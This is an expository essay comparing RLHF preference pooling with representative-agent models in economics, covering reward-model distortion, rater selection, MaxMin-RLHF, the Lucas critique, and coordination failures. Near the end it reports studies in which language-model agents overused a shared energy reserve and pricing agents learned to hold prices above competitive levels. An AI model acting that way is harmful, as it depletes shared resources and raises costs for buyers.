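RLHF can do much worse when training must keep the chatbot close to its starting model. Again let η be 10. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 get utility 1 from response c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. The remaining person gets 1 from b and nothing from the others. Suppose also that annotators almost always see a or b paired with c. Then a beats c in 0.06 percent of comparisons, and b beats c in 0.10 percent because the one person who loves b nearly always picks it. So b gets a higher score than a.

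If the starting chatbot almost never gives c, and the training penalty prevents it from learning to, training will push it from a towards b, even though average utility is 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b. The hidden weights here favour one person in a thousand over everyone else, so pooling doesn't always help the majority.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this setting can grow exponentially with η. The distortion has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently. Nash learning's guarantee still holds in all these cases. These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the chatbot starts out giving. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without that mismatch.

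A guarantee about average utility also doesn't protect any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person in the training set and used Nash learning to choose one mix of coffees for everyone. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, this mix raised welfare in the population as a whole but lowered it in several subgroups.

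Brodkey and colleagues considered six overlapping groups. One included everyone, and the others were defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Under the Nash mix, the worst-served group would have had 28 percent more welfare with the single mix that was best for it. The gap was 12 percent when the coffees were served equally often, and 8 percent under a policy that could vary by group. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average in a reserved sample. The gap might be smaller for groups chosen without looking at their tastes.

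### Who does the rating

Developers also set weights when they recruit annotators. In the 80–20 example, a developer could make the reward model favour B just by recruiting a third of the annotators from the minority.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the effect of who is recruited to rate responses. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven language models separately on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

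Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' feedback was 0.046. These small but statistically significant effects appeared across the seven models.

The results show that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that some groups' feedback produces better models, because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard. Black and conservative raters found the original responses more emotionally aware than white and liberal raters did. A judge whose idea of emotional awareness resembled that of the Black and conservative raters might have ranked the models differently. Ali and colleagues found 85 percent agreement between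 the automated scores and human experts, but we would still need to know whose standard the experts applied.

People within each group often disagreed. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained on women's feedback thus serves a representative woman, which has the same problems on a smaller scale.

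Ali and colleagues also compared ways to handle disagreement among people who had rated the same response:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

A majority vote gives no weight to the raters it overrules, and keeping only unanimous cases discards everyone's opinion about contested ones. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. The extra training data this supplied can't be the main reason, since averaging did nearly as well with one rating per response. Unlike a majority vote, averaging lets one rater's strong objection cancel out two raters' mild approval.

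### Putting all the weight on the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the weights openly, in favour of whichever group does worst. The paper also proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when a chatbot learns from one pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

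The problem appeared in an experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model, and film reviews from IMDb. The majority of the constructed population wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. Short positive reviews would have satisfied everyone, but with a single reward the model learned to write positive reviews and not to keep them short, so the minority didn't get what it wanted.

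MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the chatbot to

maximize the minimum over groups of (expected reward for the group − penalty for drifting)

The method puts all the weight on the group with the lowest expected reward, whether that group contains 1 percent of people or 99 percent. It also violates Harsanyi's second condition in the way Diamond wanted. If only Ann or Bob can have the concert ticket, it ranks a coin toss above giving the ticket to either of them, because the toss raises the lower expected utility from 0 to 0.5.

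Small groups may still do badly in practice. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the IMDb experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and a minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20 percent. The method learns each group's reward only from that group's data, so it estimates a small group's reward poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning the relevant features from everyone's data and only the relative importance of those features from each group's data. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

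MaxMin-RLHF also compares the level of one group's reward with the level of another's, a problem that more accurate reward models don't solve. Comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward, so developers have to set each group's zero point by convention. In the 80–20 example, suppose the majority's rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's are 0 for A and 10 for B. Ignoring the penalty, the lower of the two groups' expected rewards is highest when the chatbot gives A 91 percent of the time. If developers subtract 10 from both of the minority's rewards, they become −10 for A and 0 for B. The minority's preferences and their strength stay the same, but the minority now has the lower expected reward whenever the chatbot sometimes gives A, so the lower expected reward is highest when the chatbot always gives B.

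## Why the stand-in changes when policy changes

Suppose Ann and Bob each have an income of 100. Ann spends half of hers on food, and Bob spends a quarter of his. An economist could represent them as one household that spends 75 of its 200 on food. If the government takes 50 in tax, this household will cut its food spending to 56.25. Ann and Bob will actually spend 50 if Ann pays the tax and 62.5 if Bob pays it.

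Kirman's second charge is that a representative may match a population before a policy change but not afterwards, because the change affects people differently. Economists often note that they are ignoring distribution, but Kirman points out that many policies are meant to affect some people more than others.

### Margin rules and production subsidies

One of Kirman's two examples comes from the stock market. A margin requirement sets the share of a stock purchase that investors must pay with their own money instead of borrowing. Some people had suggested that it would make prices less volatile. In *Animal Spirits, Margin Requirements, and Stock Price Volatility*, Kupiec and Sharpe (1991) modelled a market in which the mix of bold and cautious investors varies at random from one generation to the next. They found that a margin requirement could either raise or lower volatility, depending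 on what makes investors' average willingness to take risks vary.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is one share per investor, and an investor with risk tolerance t wants to hold t × (100 − price)/10 shares. Average risk tolerance is 2 in good times and 1 in bad times, so the price is 95 in good times and 90 in bad times. Two markets could both fit this description:

- In the first market, everyone has a tolerance of 1 in bad times. In good times, half of investors become bold, with a tolerance of 3, and the rest stay at 1.
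- In the second market, everyone has a tolerance of 2 in good times. In bad times, half of investors have a tolerance of 1.5 and the rest 0.5.

Now suppose a margin rule stops anyone from holding more than 1.25 shares. In the first market, the bold investors want 1.5 shares each in good times. The rule forces them to hold fewer, and the cautious investors will hold the rest only if the price falls to 92.5, which shrinks the gap between the prices in good and bad times from 5 to 2.5. In the second market, the rule restricts the bolder investors in bad times, which pushes the price down from 90 to 85 and widens the gap to 10.

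The same representative investor fits both markets before the rule. It always holds one share because it has nobody to trade with, so the rule never restricts it and the model predicts no change in either market.

The evidence on whether real margin rules can control volatility is inconclusive. Kupiec (1997), in *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity*, reviewed the research and found no undisputed evidence that regulators can use margin rules this way. Guo, Wang and Wu (2009), in *Financial Leverage and Market Volatility with Diverse Beliefs*, note that the American requirement has not changed since the 1970s, which leaves little variation to study. In their model, investors disagree about a stock's prospects and the rule always restricts some of them. Under certain conditions, a stricter rule makes prices more stable.

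Kirman's other example comes from John Geweke, who showed in 1985 that an economist who relies on a representative agent can miscalculate the effects of subsidies to production. This could happen in an industry with two firms. Suppose that when the price rises by 1, one firm produces 3 more units and the other produces 1 more. An economist who sees only the total might model the industry as two typical firms that each add 2 units. The economist would then predict that a subsidy of 1 per unit, paid to only one firm, will add 2 units at an unchanged market price, but it will add 3 or 1, depending on which firm gets it.

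Geweke's general point was that economists who use totals to evaluate a policy assume that "the aggregator function is structural with respect to the policy intervention", meaning that the policy doesn't change how individual behaviour adds up. Altissimo, Siviero and Terlizzese (2002) built on his work in *How Deep are the Deep Parameters?* to show that when people differ, the estimated behaviour of a representative agent depends on policy.

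### A simulated economy with known answers

These examples show that the problem can occur, but not how large it is. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide measured its size in a simulated economy, where they could work out the true effect of any policy (*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, 2010).

The households in this economy have the same preferences, but their productivity differs and varies over time. They can't insure themselves against bad luck, and they can borrow only a limited amount. Each quarter, a household either works a fixed number of hours or doesn't work at all. Chang and colleagues chose the details to resemble the United States, with taxes and transfers set at their 1984 levels. However, wealth in the model is less concentrated at the top than in reality.

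They then fitted a representative-agent model to the economy's total output, consumption and employment, and it fitted very well. With 50 years of simulated data, a standard statistical test favoured it over a more flexible model by odds of about ten billion to one, though with real American data the same test strongly favoured the flexible model. The good fit to the simulated data relied on letting the representative's tastes shift at random. These shifts accounted for 38 percent of the variation in hours worked, although no household's tastes ever changed. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* similarly reports that a single household's preferences would have to be unstable or otherwise abnormal to explain such data.

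Chang and colleagues then changed the policy, simulated the economy again and refitted the representative. They focused on its labour supply elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which hours rise when the wage is temporarily 1 percent higher. This elasticity is supposed to be a fixed feature of the representative's preferences. It was 2.14 under the original policy, 1.44 when the tax on wages fell from 29 to 22 percent, and 3.58 when transfers to households rose from 36 to 50 percent of government spending. The elasticity in the individual households' preferences was 0.4 throughout.

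The elasticity changed because it mostly reflects how many households are close to taking or leaving a job. When the wage tax fell, employment rose from 60 to 64 percent. Fewer of the households still without work were close to taking a job, so a further wage rise would have drawn in fewer workers. The new workers were also less productive than the existing ones, so average productivity fell. In a representative-agent model, this appears as a decline in technology.

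An economist with data only from the original policy would have assumed that the representative stayed the same. Chang and colleagues compared this economist's predictions with the true long-run effects of the policy change. They measured the change in welfare as the percentage change in everyone's consumption that would be worth as much as the policy change.

| New policy | Hours, true change | Hours, predicted | Welfare, true change | Welfare, predicted |
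|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower wage tax | +6.06% | +2.96 to +3.15% | +4.51% | +6.60 to +6.68% |
| Higher capital tax | −0.23% | −0.31 to −0.28% | −2.61% | −3.52 to −3.25% |
| More transfers | −5.45% | −3.22 to −3.04% | +5.80% | +3.10 to +3.18% |
| 1960 taxes and transfers | +9.44% | +5.18 to +5.51% | −3.09% | +0.16 to +0.44% |
| 2004 taxes and transfers | −0.21% | −0.21 to −0.20% | +4.07% | +3.75 to +3.79% |

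The predicted ranges should contain the true value 90 percent of the time, but they nearly always miss it. The representative also ranks the five policies wrongly. It likes the lower wage tax best, but more transfers would do the most good. It slightly favours a return to the policy of 1960, which is the worst of the five. Transfers are worth more than the model predicts because they partly insure households against bad luck, and a single household with average luck needs less insurance.

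Macroeconomists adopted the representative agent to meet the Lucas critique, but Chang and colleagues' representative agent fits past data well and its predictions fail when policy changes, just as Lucas warned. The individual households' preferences stay the same under every policy, so the fault lies in using one household to represent them all, not in modelling people as optimizers.

The failure also depends on the details of the economy. The capital tax barely affected who worked, and the representative's predictions for it were more accurate. When Chang and colleagues let households vary their hours freely, the representative's elasticity was 0.37 or 0.38 under every policy they tried. They also cite a study by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi in which the parameters of a simplified model changed with monetary policy, but the policies derived from the model were still good.

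Economists can allow for the problem by assuming that the representative agent's parameters may shift. Chang and colleagues tried this for the wage tax and the transfers. Their predicted ranges widened enough to contain the true effects on output and consumption, but still missed those on hours and welfare.

### The same people, a different winner

A reward model can also change when nobody's preferences do. In the earlier example, 55 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A freely fitted reward model ranks the responses by Borda score, which depends on how often each response is drawn for comparison. Halpern and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their version of the theorem.

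When each response made up a third of the sample, B led A by 0.65 to 0.53. Now suppose C makes up only 5 percent, and A and B share the rest equally. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, the scores are:

- A: 0.475 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.526
- B: 0.475 × 0.45 + 0.475 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.501

A now ranks first. B's advantage came from everyone preferring it to C, which matters less when C is rare. In this population, B ranks first when C makes up more than 10 percent of the sample, and A ranks first when C makes up less.

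Training can push the sample across this line. Suppose a chatbot initially gives the three responses equally often, and developers train it on the first reward model with a fairly weak penalty for drifting (β = 2 in the idealized formula). It will then give B 72 percent of the time, A 25 percent and C 3 percent. If the developers fit a new reward model to new comparisons of this chatbot's responses, A will rank first because the first round of training made C rare.

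This resembles the simulated economy, where a new policy changed the representative but not the preferences of the people it stood for. However, the households in that economy behaved differently under the new policy, while the annotators would answer any given comparison as before. Developers can therefore avoid the reversal by keeping the mix of sampled responses fixed, though they still have to choose the mix. Nash learning also avoids it, because it gives A no matter how often developers sample each response.

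### Counting the same answer several times

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones and have long known that adding clones can change who wins under Borda's rule. Chatbots produce many clones because they often express the same answer in different words. Suppose a sample contains ten wordings of A, ten of B and one of C, and annotators don't care about the wording. C makes up less than 5 percent of the sample, so A ranks first. Adding two more wordings of C raises its share to 13 percent and puts B first.

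Developers can merge exact copies before fitting, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment (2025)* argues that this isn't enough, because chatbots seldom repeat a response word for word. They are more likely to replace an adjective with a synonym or change the grammar slightly. A reward model should therefore be robust to approximate clones. When developers add a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all the responses already in the sample should barely change. The usual Bradley–Terry fit does not guarantee this.

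The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Picture every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. Each sampled response y gets a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other sampled response. A comparison between y and z then counts in proportion to

w(y) × w(z)

A new wording of C takes most of its weight from the existing wordings of C, so the total weight on C hardly changes. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this method, combined with a penalty on large scores, is robust to approximate clones.

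The proof assumes that similar responses get similar percentages of support. "Take the pills with alcohol" and "Don't take the pills with alcohol" differ by one word, so the assumption fails if their similar wording puts them close together in the space. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights also depend on how developers build the space. In the 55–45 population, B ranks first if the region around C fills a third of the space, and A ranks first if that region fills a twentieth. The remedy stops the ranking from depending on accidental repetition, but developers still influence the winner when they decide which responses count as similar.

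Nash learning, which near-copies can upset however close they are to the original, is at least unaffected by exact ones.

### When the system changes its users

So far, the people have stayed the same, but a deployed chatbot could also change who uses it. That would be a closer parallel to a policy that moves households in and out of work. Suppose the chatbot's users are the 55–45 population, and a fifth of those who don't get their favourite response leave. If the chatbot always gives B, it loses 11 of the 55 people who prefer A, and the remaining users prefer B by 45 to 44. If it always gives A, it loses 9 of the 45 who prefer B, and the remaining users prefer A by 55 to 36. In both cases, a developer who surveyed the remaining users would find that most of them prefer the response the chatbot already gives.

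The chatbot could also change what people want. If it always gave B and nobody left, but about 6 of the 55 people who preferred A came to prefer B, the split would be almost the same as when 11 of them left. The developer could tell the two cases apart only by knowing who made each choice. Even that wouldn't show whether those 6 people had learned something, grown used to B or given in to persuasion. The economic critique doesn't help much here because it generally treats individual tastes as fixed. Someone has to decide whether the chatbot should serve the preferences people had before they used it or the ones they have now.

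There is good evidence that the way people are asked can affect the preferences they express. Ghafouri and colleagues review research in which people chose one of two options but gave the other a higher numerical rating. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate. A developer who switched from comparisons to ratings, or reworded the instructions, might therefore get a different reward model from the same annotators.

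This evidence concerns how people respond to questions and doesn't test the economic prediction on a deployed AI system. The experiments by Ali and colleagues and by Nasipuri and colleagues don't test it either, because neither team followed people as they used a chatbot trained on their feedback. We can prove that a reward model may change with the responses developers sample. Whether deployment changes users enough to make an existing reward model seriously wrong is an empirical question that these studies leave open.

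A direct test could follow Chang and colleagues' design. Researchers would fit a reward model to a group's comparisons, randomly assign its members to different chatbots for several months, and then ask everyone to judge the same pairs again. They would need a control group that used no chatbot, because people's answers can change even without using one. In a 1964 study that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions often bore little relation to the ones they had given months earlier. Researchers would also need to track people who stopped using their chatbot, because losing them from the survey could shift the group's overall answers even if nobody had changed their mind.

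## Coordination failures that a one-person model leaves out

A representative agent can match a population's choices, but it has no one to coordinate with. Kirman raises this complaint before his four charges. He thinks economists should view unemployment as a coordination failure, an outcome that is bad for everyone because separate people's plans don't fit together. A one-person model leaves this out because it contains only one person's plans.

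### A market with one trader

Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, built a model of the stock market in which no shares change hands. One consumer stands in for a large number of identical ones. Output arrives without anyone's effort, and the shareholders in each productive unit receive its output. The consumer is free to buy or sell shares but has nobody to trade with, so in equilibrium they hold every share and consume all the output.

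The model still has share prices. The price is whatever makes the consumer content to hold exactly the shares that exist:

price × U′(consumption today) = β × expected value of [U′(consumption tomorrow) × (output tomorrow + price tomorrow)]

Here U′ is the value of a little extra consumption and β is the discount factor. With logarithmic utility and a β of 0.95, a claim to the economy's whole output always costs 19 times current output. If output halves, the price halves too, even though no one sells.

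In Lucas's model, people can't disagree about what a share is worth because one representative consumer stands in for all of them. When Lucas asks what would happen if people misjudged the value of their shares, he notes that this assumption forces him to treat everyone as wrong in the same way. Nobody can benefit from private information either, because everyone has the same information.

Kirman supports his complaint by citing "no trade" theorems, including one from Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Their theorem is about many traders, though, and the reason for the lack of trade is different. The traders are risk-averse, have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, and agree on how to interpret news. Each then learns something in private. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the traders still won't agree on any new trade, as long as it is common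 knowledge that the trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

One of their examples works as a bet on a harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good, and he wins a dollar from her if it is bad. The crop report has five possible values:

| Report | Chance of this report and a good harvest | Chance of this report and a bad harvest |
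|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the report is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose it is 3. Ann thinks a good harvest is twice as likely as a bad one and Bob thinks the opposite, so both want to bet.

But Ann can learn about the report from Bob's willingness to bet. If the report were 5, she would know it and refuse. So if Bob saw "4 or 5" and Ann was willing to bet, he could infer that the report was 4, where the odds are three to one in her favour, and he would refuse. His acceptance therefore tells her that the report is 3, where the odds are even, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn the bet down.

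Ann and Bob don't trade because each reasons about what the other knows, whereas Lucas's consumer has nobody to trade with. A model with many traders can be changed to allow trade, for example by assuming that people still need insurance or that they reason less deeply about each other. Changing assumptions like these can't produce trade in a model with only one person.

### An island with many people

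Economists often explain a model with a story about a castaway on a tropical island. *Aggregate Demand Management In Search Equilibrium* (Diamond, 1980) uses such a story to explain unemployment, but "the island described here has many individuals, not one". The islanders pick coconuts from trees of different heights. A taboo forbids them to eat coconuts they have picked themselves, so anyone who climbs a tree must find someone else with coconuts to swap. The taboo represents how little people in modern economies consume of what they produce.

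In a simplified version, each day half the islanders find a low tree, which takes 3 units of effort to climb, and half find a high tree, which takes 6. The coconuts from either tree are worth 10 units to whoever eats them. Each climber then meets one other islander at random. If that person has coconuts too, they swap, and otherwise the climber's coconuts go to waste.

| Who climbs | Chance of a swap | Net gain from climbing a low tree | Net gain from climbing a high tree | Average gain per islander |
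|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Only people at low trees | 50% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0% | −3 | −6 | 0 |

Each row is an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the middle row, half the islanders stand idle under trees that would be worth climbing if everyone else climbed, even though they are willing to work and judge their chances correctly. A lone castaway with no taboo would climb every tree.

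Diamond's full model, in which people search for trees and partners continuously, can also have several equilibria. In each one, people produce too little because a climber ignores the benefit to others of having one more person to swap with. In the middle row of the table, one extra person climbing a high tree would lose 1 on average but raise other people's expected gains by 5 in total. Diamond shows that a government could correct this with a production subsidy, though he warns against drawing policy conclusions directly from such a simple model.

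Separate decision-making is enough to cause this failure, even though Diamond assumes that all the islanders are alike. The failures in the last few sections came from differences in taste, income or productivity.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, found two common elements in Diamond's model and several others that look quite unlike it. One is spillovers, where a person's action changes other people's payoffs. The other is strategic complementarity, where more effort by others makes it worthwhile for a person to do more as well. Write V(e, E) for someone's payoff when they choose effort e and everyone else chooses E. In a symmetric equilibrium, each person stops where a little more effort would no longer benefit them:

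V1 = 0

V1 is the effect of their own effort on their payoff. If everyone could raise their effort together, they would stop where

V1 + V2 = 0

Cooper and John describe the condition for the cooperative solution, which takes into account the effect of others' effort, as maximizing the welfare of a representative agent. A one-person model therefore assumes the cooperative solution and misses the possibility that people won't reach it. In Cooper and John's model, several symmetric equilibria can exist only if there is strategic complementarity. If more effort by one person always benefits the others, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most effort.

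The tea and coffee economy also had three equilibria, but moving from one to another helped one person at the other's expense. On the island, everyone agrees on which equilibrium is best, but they may still fail to reach it.

To produce this result, a model needs some obstacle to coordination, such as the difficulty of finding a partner, as well as many people. Cooper notes in another paper that coordination failures can't happen under perfect competition with flexible wages and prices, where an imaginary auctioneer in effect coordinates everyone's plans. Economists still work on models with such obstacles. *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025), for instance, develops a quantitative theory of booms and recessions in which firms want to produce more when other firms do.

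### The argument before Congress

On 20 July 2010, two years after the financial crisis, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on what modern macroeconomics could offer. Its chairman, Miller, put unemployment at just under 10 percent, or more than 16 percent including people who had given up looking and part-time workers who wanted full-time jobs (*Building a Science of Economics for the Real World*, 2010). The hearing focused on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe how a whole economy responds over time to random shocks.

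Robert Solow, the best-known critic of representative-agent models, complained in *Prepared Statement* (2010) that they contain only one person, who is worker, owner and consumer at once, plans carefully and lives forever. With only one person there are "no conflicts of interest, no incompatible expectations, no deceptions". The models also leave out unemployment that is "pure waste", where a competent worker would accept the going wage but a market failure prevents the job from existing. They have to treat idleness as voluntary, for example as a preference for leisure now. Solow added that the models assume from the start that governments shouldn't try to fight recessions, because if the economy is already doing the best it can, government action can only make things worse.

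In *Testimony before the Committee on Science and Technology*, V. V. Chari (2010) of the University of Minnesota defended the field against seven common criticisms, calling all of them false. He answered the charge that the models have a representative agent by citing work by Rao Aiyagari, Per Krusell, Tony Smith and others on economies whose people differ. Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed the standard model of the labour market, which is specifically about unemployment and the obstacles to finding work. Many central banks used New Keynesian models, in which wages and prices adjust slowly. About 50 of some 440 papers at a then-recent conference dealt with policy, and Chari said that none of the 50 concluded that the government should do nothing.

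Some of this did not answer Solow, who had acknowledged that modellers were adding slow-moving prices and other frictions but objected that a single optimizer remained at the centre. Chari's strongest reply on coordination was the labour-market model, not the models in which people differ. Households with different wealth can still coordinate, and Diamond's islanders can fail to coordinate even though they are identical. The scientific background to the 2010 Nobel Prize, which Diamond, Mortensen and Pissarides shared a few months after the hearing, confirms that in models of this kind "efficiency cannot be expected".

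Solow could still ask how often economists combined these pieces. A reader commenting on *Solow in Grumpy Old Man Mode* (2010), a blog post attacking his testimony, thought the reply disingenuous. The reader said that Jordi Galí's textbook contained no models with differing agents, and asked how many papers before 2006 had combined the main New Keynesian model with the Mortensen-Pissarides model. A blog comment is thin evidence, but the reader was right to separate whether such models existed from how often economists used them. Chari showed that economists had models without the features Solow disliked, whereas Solow was describing the approach he thought dominated elite universities and many central banks.

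Chari also conceded that the models had given too little weight to the risks before the crisis, and that economists had no satisfactory model of the financial regulation Congress had just passed. He thought the remedy was more research of the same general kind, since DSGE methods can model almost any coherent account of the economy. This flexibility is a reason to keep using DSGE methods, but it doesn't justify the choice of a representative agent.

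### Ten faithful assistants

Suppose ten people each own an AI assistant that understands its owner perfectly and always does what is best for them. All ten assistants can use a shared resource. Each use gives the assistant's owner a benefit of 3 and takes 0.5 from each of the ten owners, including that one.

| Other assistants using the resource | Owner's result if their own assistant uses it | Owner's result if it does not |
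|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 9 | −2 | −4.5 |

Each owner is 2.5 better off if their own assistant uses the resource, whatever the other assistants do. All ten assistants therefore use it, and every owner ends up at −2, although they would all have had 0 if none had used it.

This problem cannot arise in a model with one principal. If one person owned all ten assistants, each use would bring that person a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, so the assistants would leave the resource alone. A developer would not find the problem by testing each assistant separately, because each one passes any test of whether it serves its owner. Making the assistants more faithful doesn't help either. An assistant that failed to use the resource because of a fault would leave its owner 2.5 worse off and the other nine people 4.5 better off in total.

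This problem is harder to fix than the island's. An islander who expects everyone else to climb will want to climb too, so a change in expectations could be enough. An owner who expects the other nine assistants to hold back still does best if their own doesn't. An owner who holds back alone also ends up worse off, as the last row of the table shows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which analyzes AI agents that work across organizations, similarly warns that agents that respect a shared resource will quickly lose out to agents that don't.

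Andrew Critch and David Krueger have a vocabulary for such cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They classify situations by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems:

- Single/single: one person with one assistant.
- Single/multi: one person with several AI systems.
- Multi/single: many people served by one chatbot, as in RLHF with pooled annotators.
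- Multi/multi: the ten owners and their ten assistants.

An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organized enough for an AI system to model it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when modeling a group this way is justified, which is the same question the representative agent raises in economics. They argue that single/single situations, with one stakeholder and one AI system, tend not to last. Once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, other people will want a share of control, and the system's creators or their competitors will have reasons to make more copies.

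Private information becomes a problem as soon as there are several AI systems, even if they have only one owner. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider a supervising agent that divides a task among other agents. Each of them sees material the supervisor doesn't, which matters if their goals diverge from the supervisor's.

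Measuring disagreement between people doesn't reveal a coordination failure. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) criticize research that treats humanity as a monolith. They propose measuring misalignment by the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population, human or AI, have incompatible goals. For ten people split evenly between two incompatible goals, that chance is 56 percent. But people who share a goal never conflict on this measure, so it would show no misalignment among the islanders, who would all choose the same outcome.

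### Experiments with several agents

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether language models would preserve a shared resource. Four agents each ran a household that produced surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. By day, an agent could store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to a shared reserve. At night, it could reduce its household's use or request energy from the reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going and said nothing about preserving the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate, trade or see what the others had put in or taken out. In each run, all four agents were copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

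The reserve renewed itself like a fish stock, fastest at a medium level and more slowly when nearly empty. Suppose such a reserve regains at most 10 units per round, when it is half full. Four households can take a total of 10 units each round and keep it half full indefinitely. If they take 12, it shrinks, and once it is less than half full, it also recovers more slowly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and varied how quickly the reserve renewed itself. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate of renewal, but overused it when demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate. In the 20 percent case, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which left the same agents with less energy to draw on later.

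The average request was almost exactly what the households needed, so the agents may simply have asked for what they needed each night. If so, their success when energy was plentiful didn't come from restraint either. It is also unclear how much of the failure came from having separate agents. The researchers calculated that four selfish but patient agents would preserve the reserve because they would need it later. The agents in the experiment behaved more like impatient ones. In the example of the ten assistants, by contrast, patience and perfect reasoning don't help. Letting one copy of a model run all four households would separate the effects of impatience from those of divided control. The agents also had objectives but no human owners, so the experiment only partly resembles the example of the ten assistants.

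Other studies have found similar results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier set of simulations about fishing, grazing and pollution. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

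When AI agents set prices, the danger is that they coordinate too well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing agents, some of them language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017 also shows this effect. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms explore too little, so they may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. The higher prices benefit sellers at buyers' expense, so whether coordination counts as a success depends on whose agents are coordinating.

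Hadfield and Koh also cite a 2025 study of AI agents bargaining on people's behalf, which found "large disparities" in the agents' ability to get good deals. They point to another danger that would remain even if every agent bargained skilfully. A person often does better by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and an owner can make an AI agent as stubborn as they like. Suppose two owners have 10 to divide. If one sends an agent that refuses anything less than 6 and the other's agent accepts whatever it can get, the first owner gets at least 6. If both send stubborn agents, there is no deal and the 10 is lost, even though each agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

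### Leaving it to law and markets

One reply is that none of this calls for different alignment methods. Economists usually manage a shared resource by changing what it costs to use, rather than what people want. In the example of the ten assistants, each use harms the other nine owners by 4.5 in total. If an authority charges 4.5 per use, using the resource leaves an owner 2 worse off, so assistants that care only about their owners won't use it. Monitoring and graduated penalties can also work. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, whose work Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss, found communities that preserved shared resources this way. The energy experiment doesn't test this reply, because it gave the agents no way to make or enforce rules.

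AI agents might even coordinate better than people. Hadfield and Koh expect them to make it easier to find products and compare prices, which should ease the kind of problem Diamond described, though they wonder whether too many automated searches could cause congestion. They also discuss agents that can read each other's code. Suppose each of the ten assistants runs a program that leaves the resource alone if the other nine run the same program, and uses it otherwise. If one owner switches to a program that uses the resource anyway, the other nine assistants use it too, and that owner gets −2 instead of 0, so nobody has a reason to switch.

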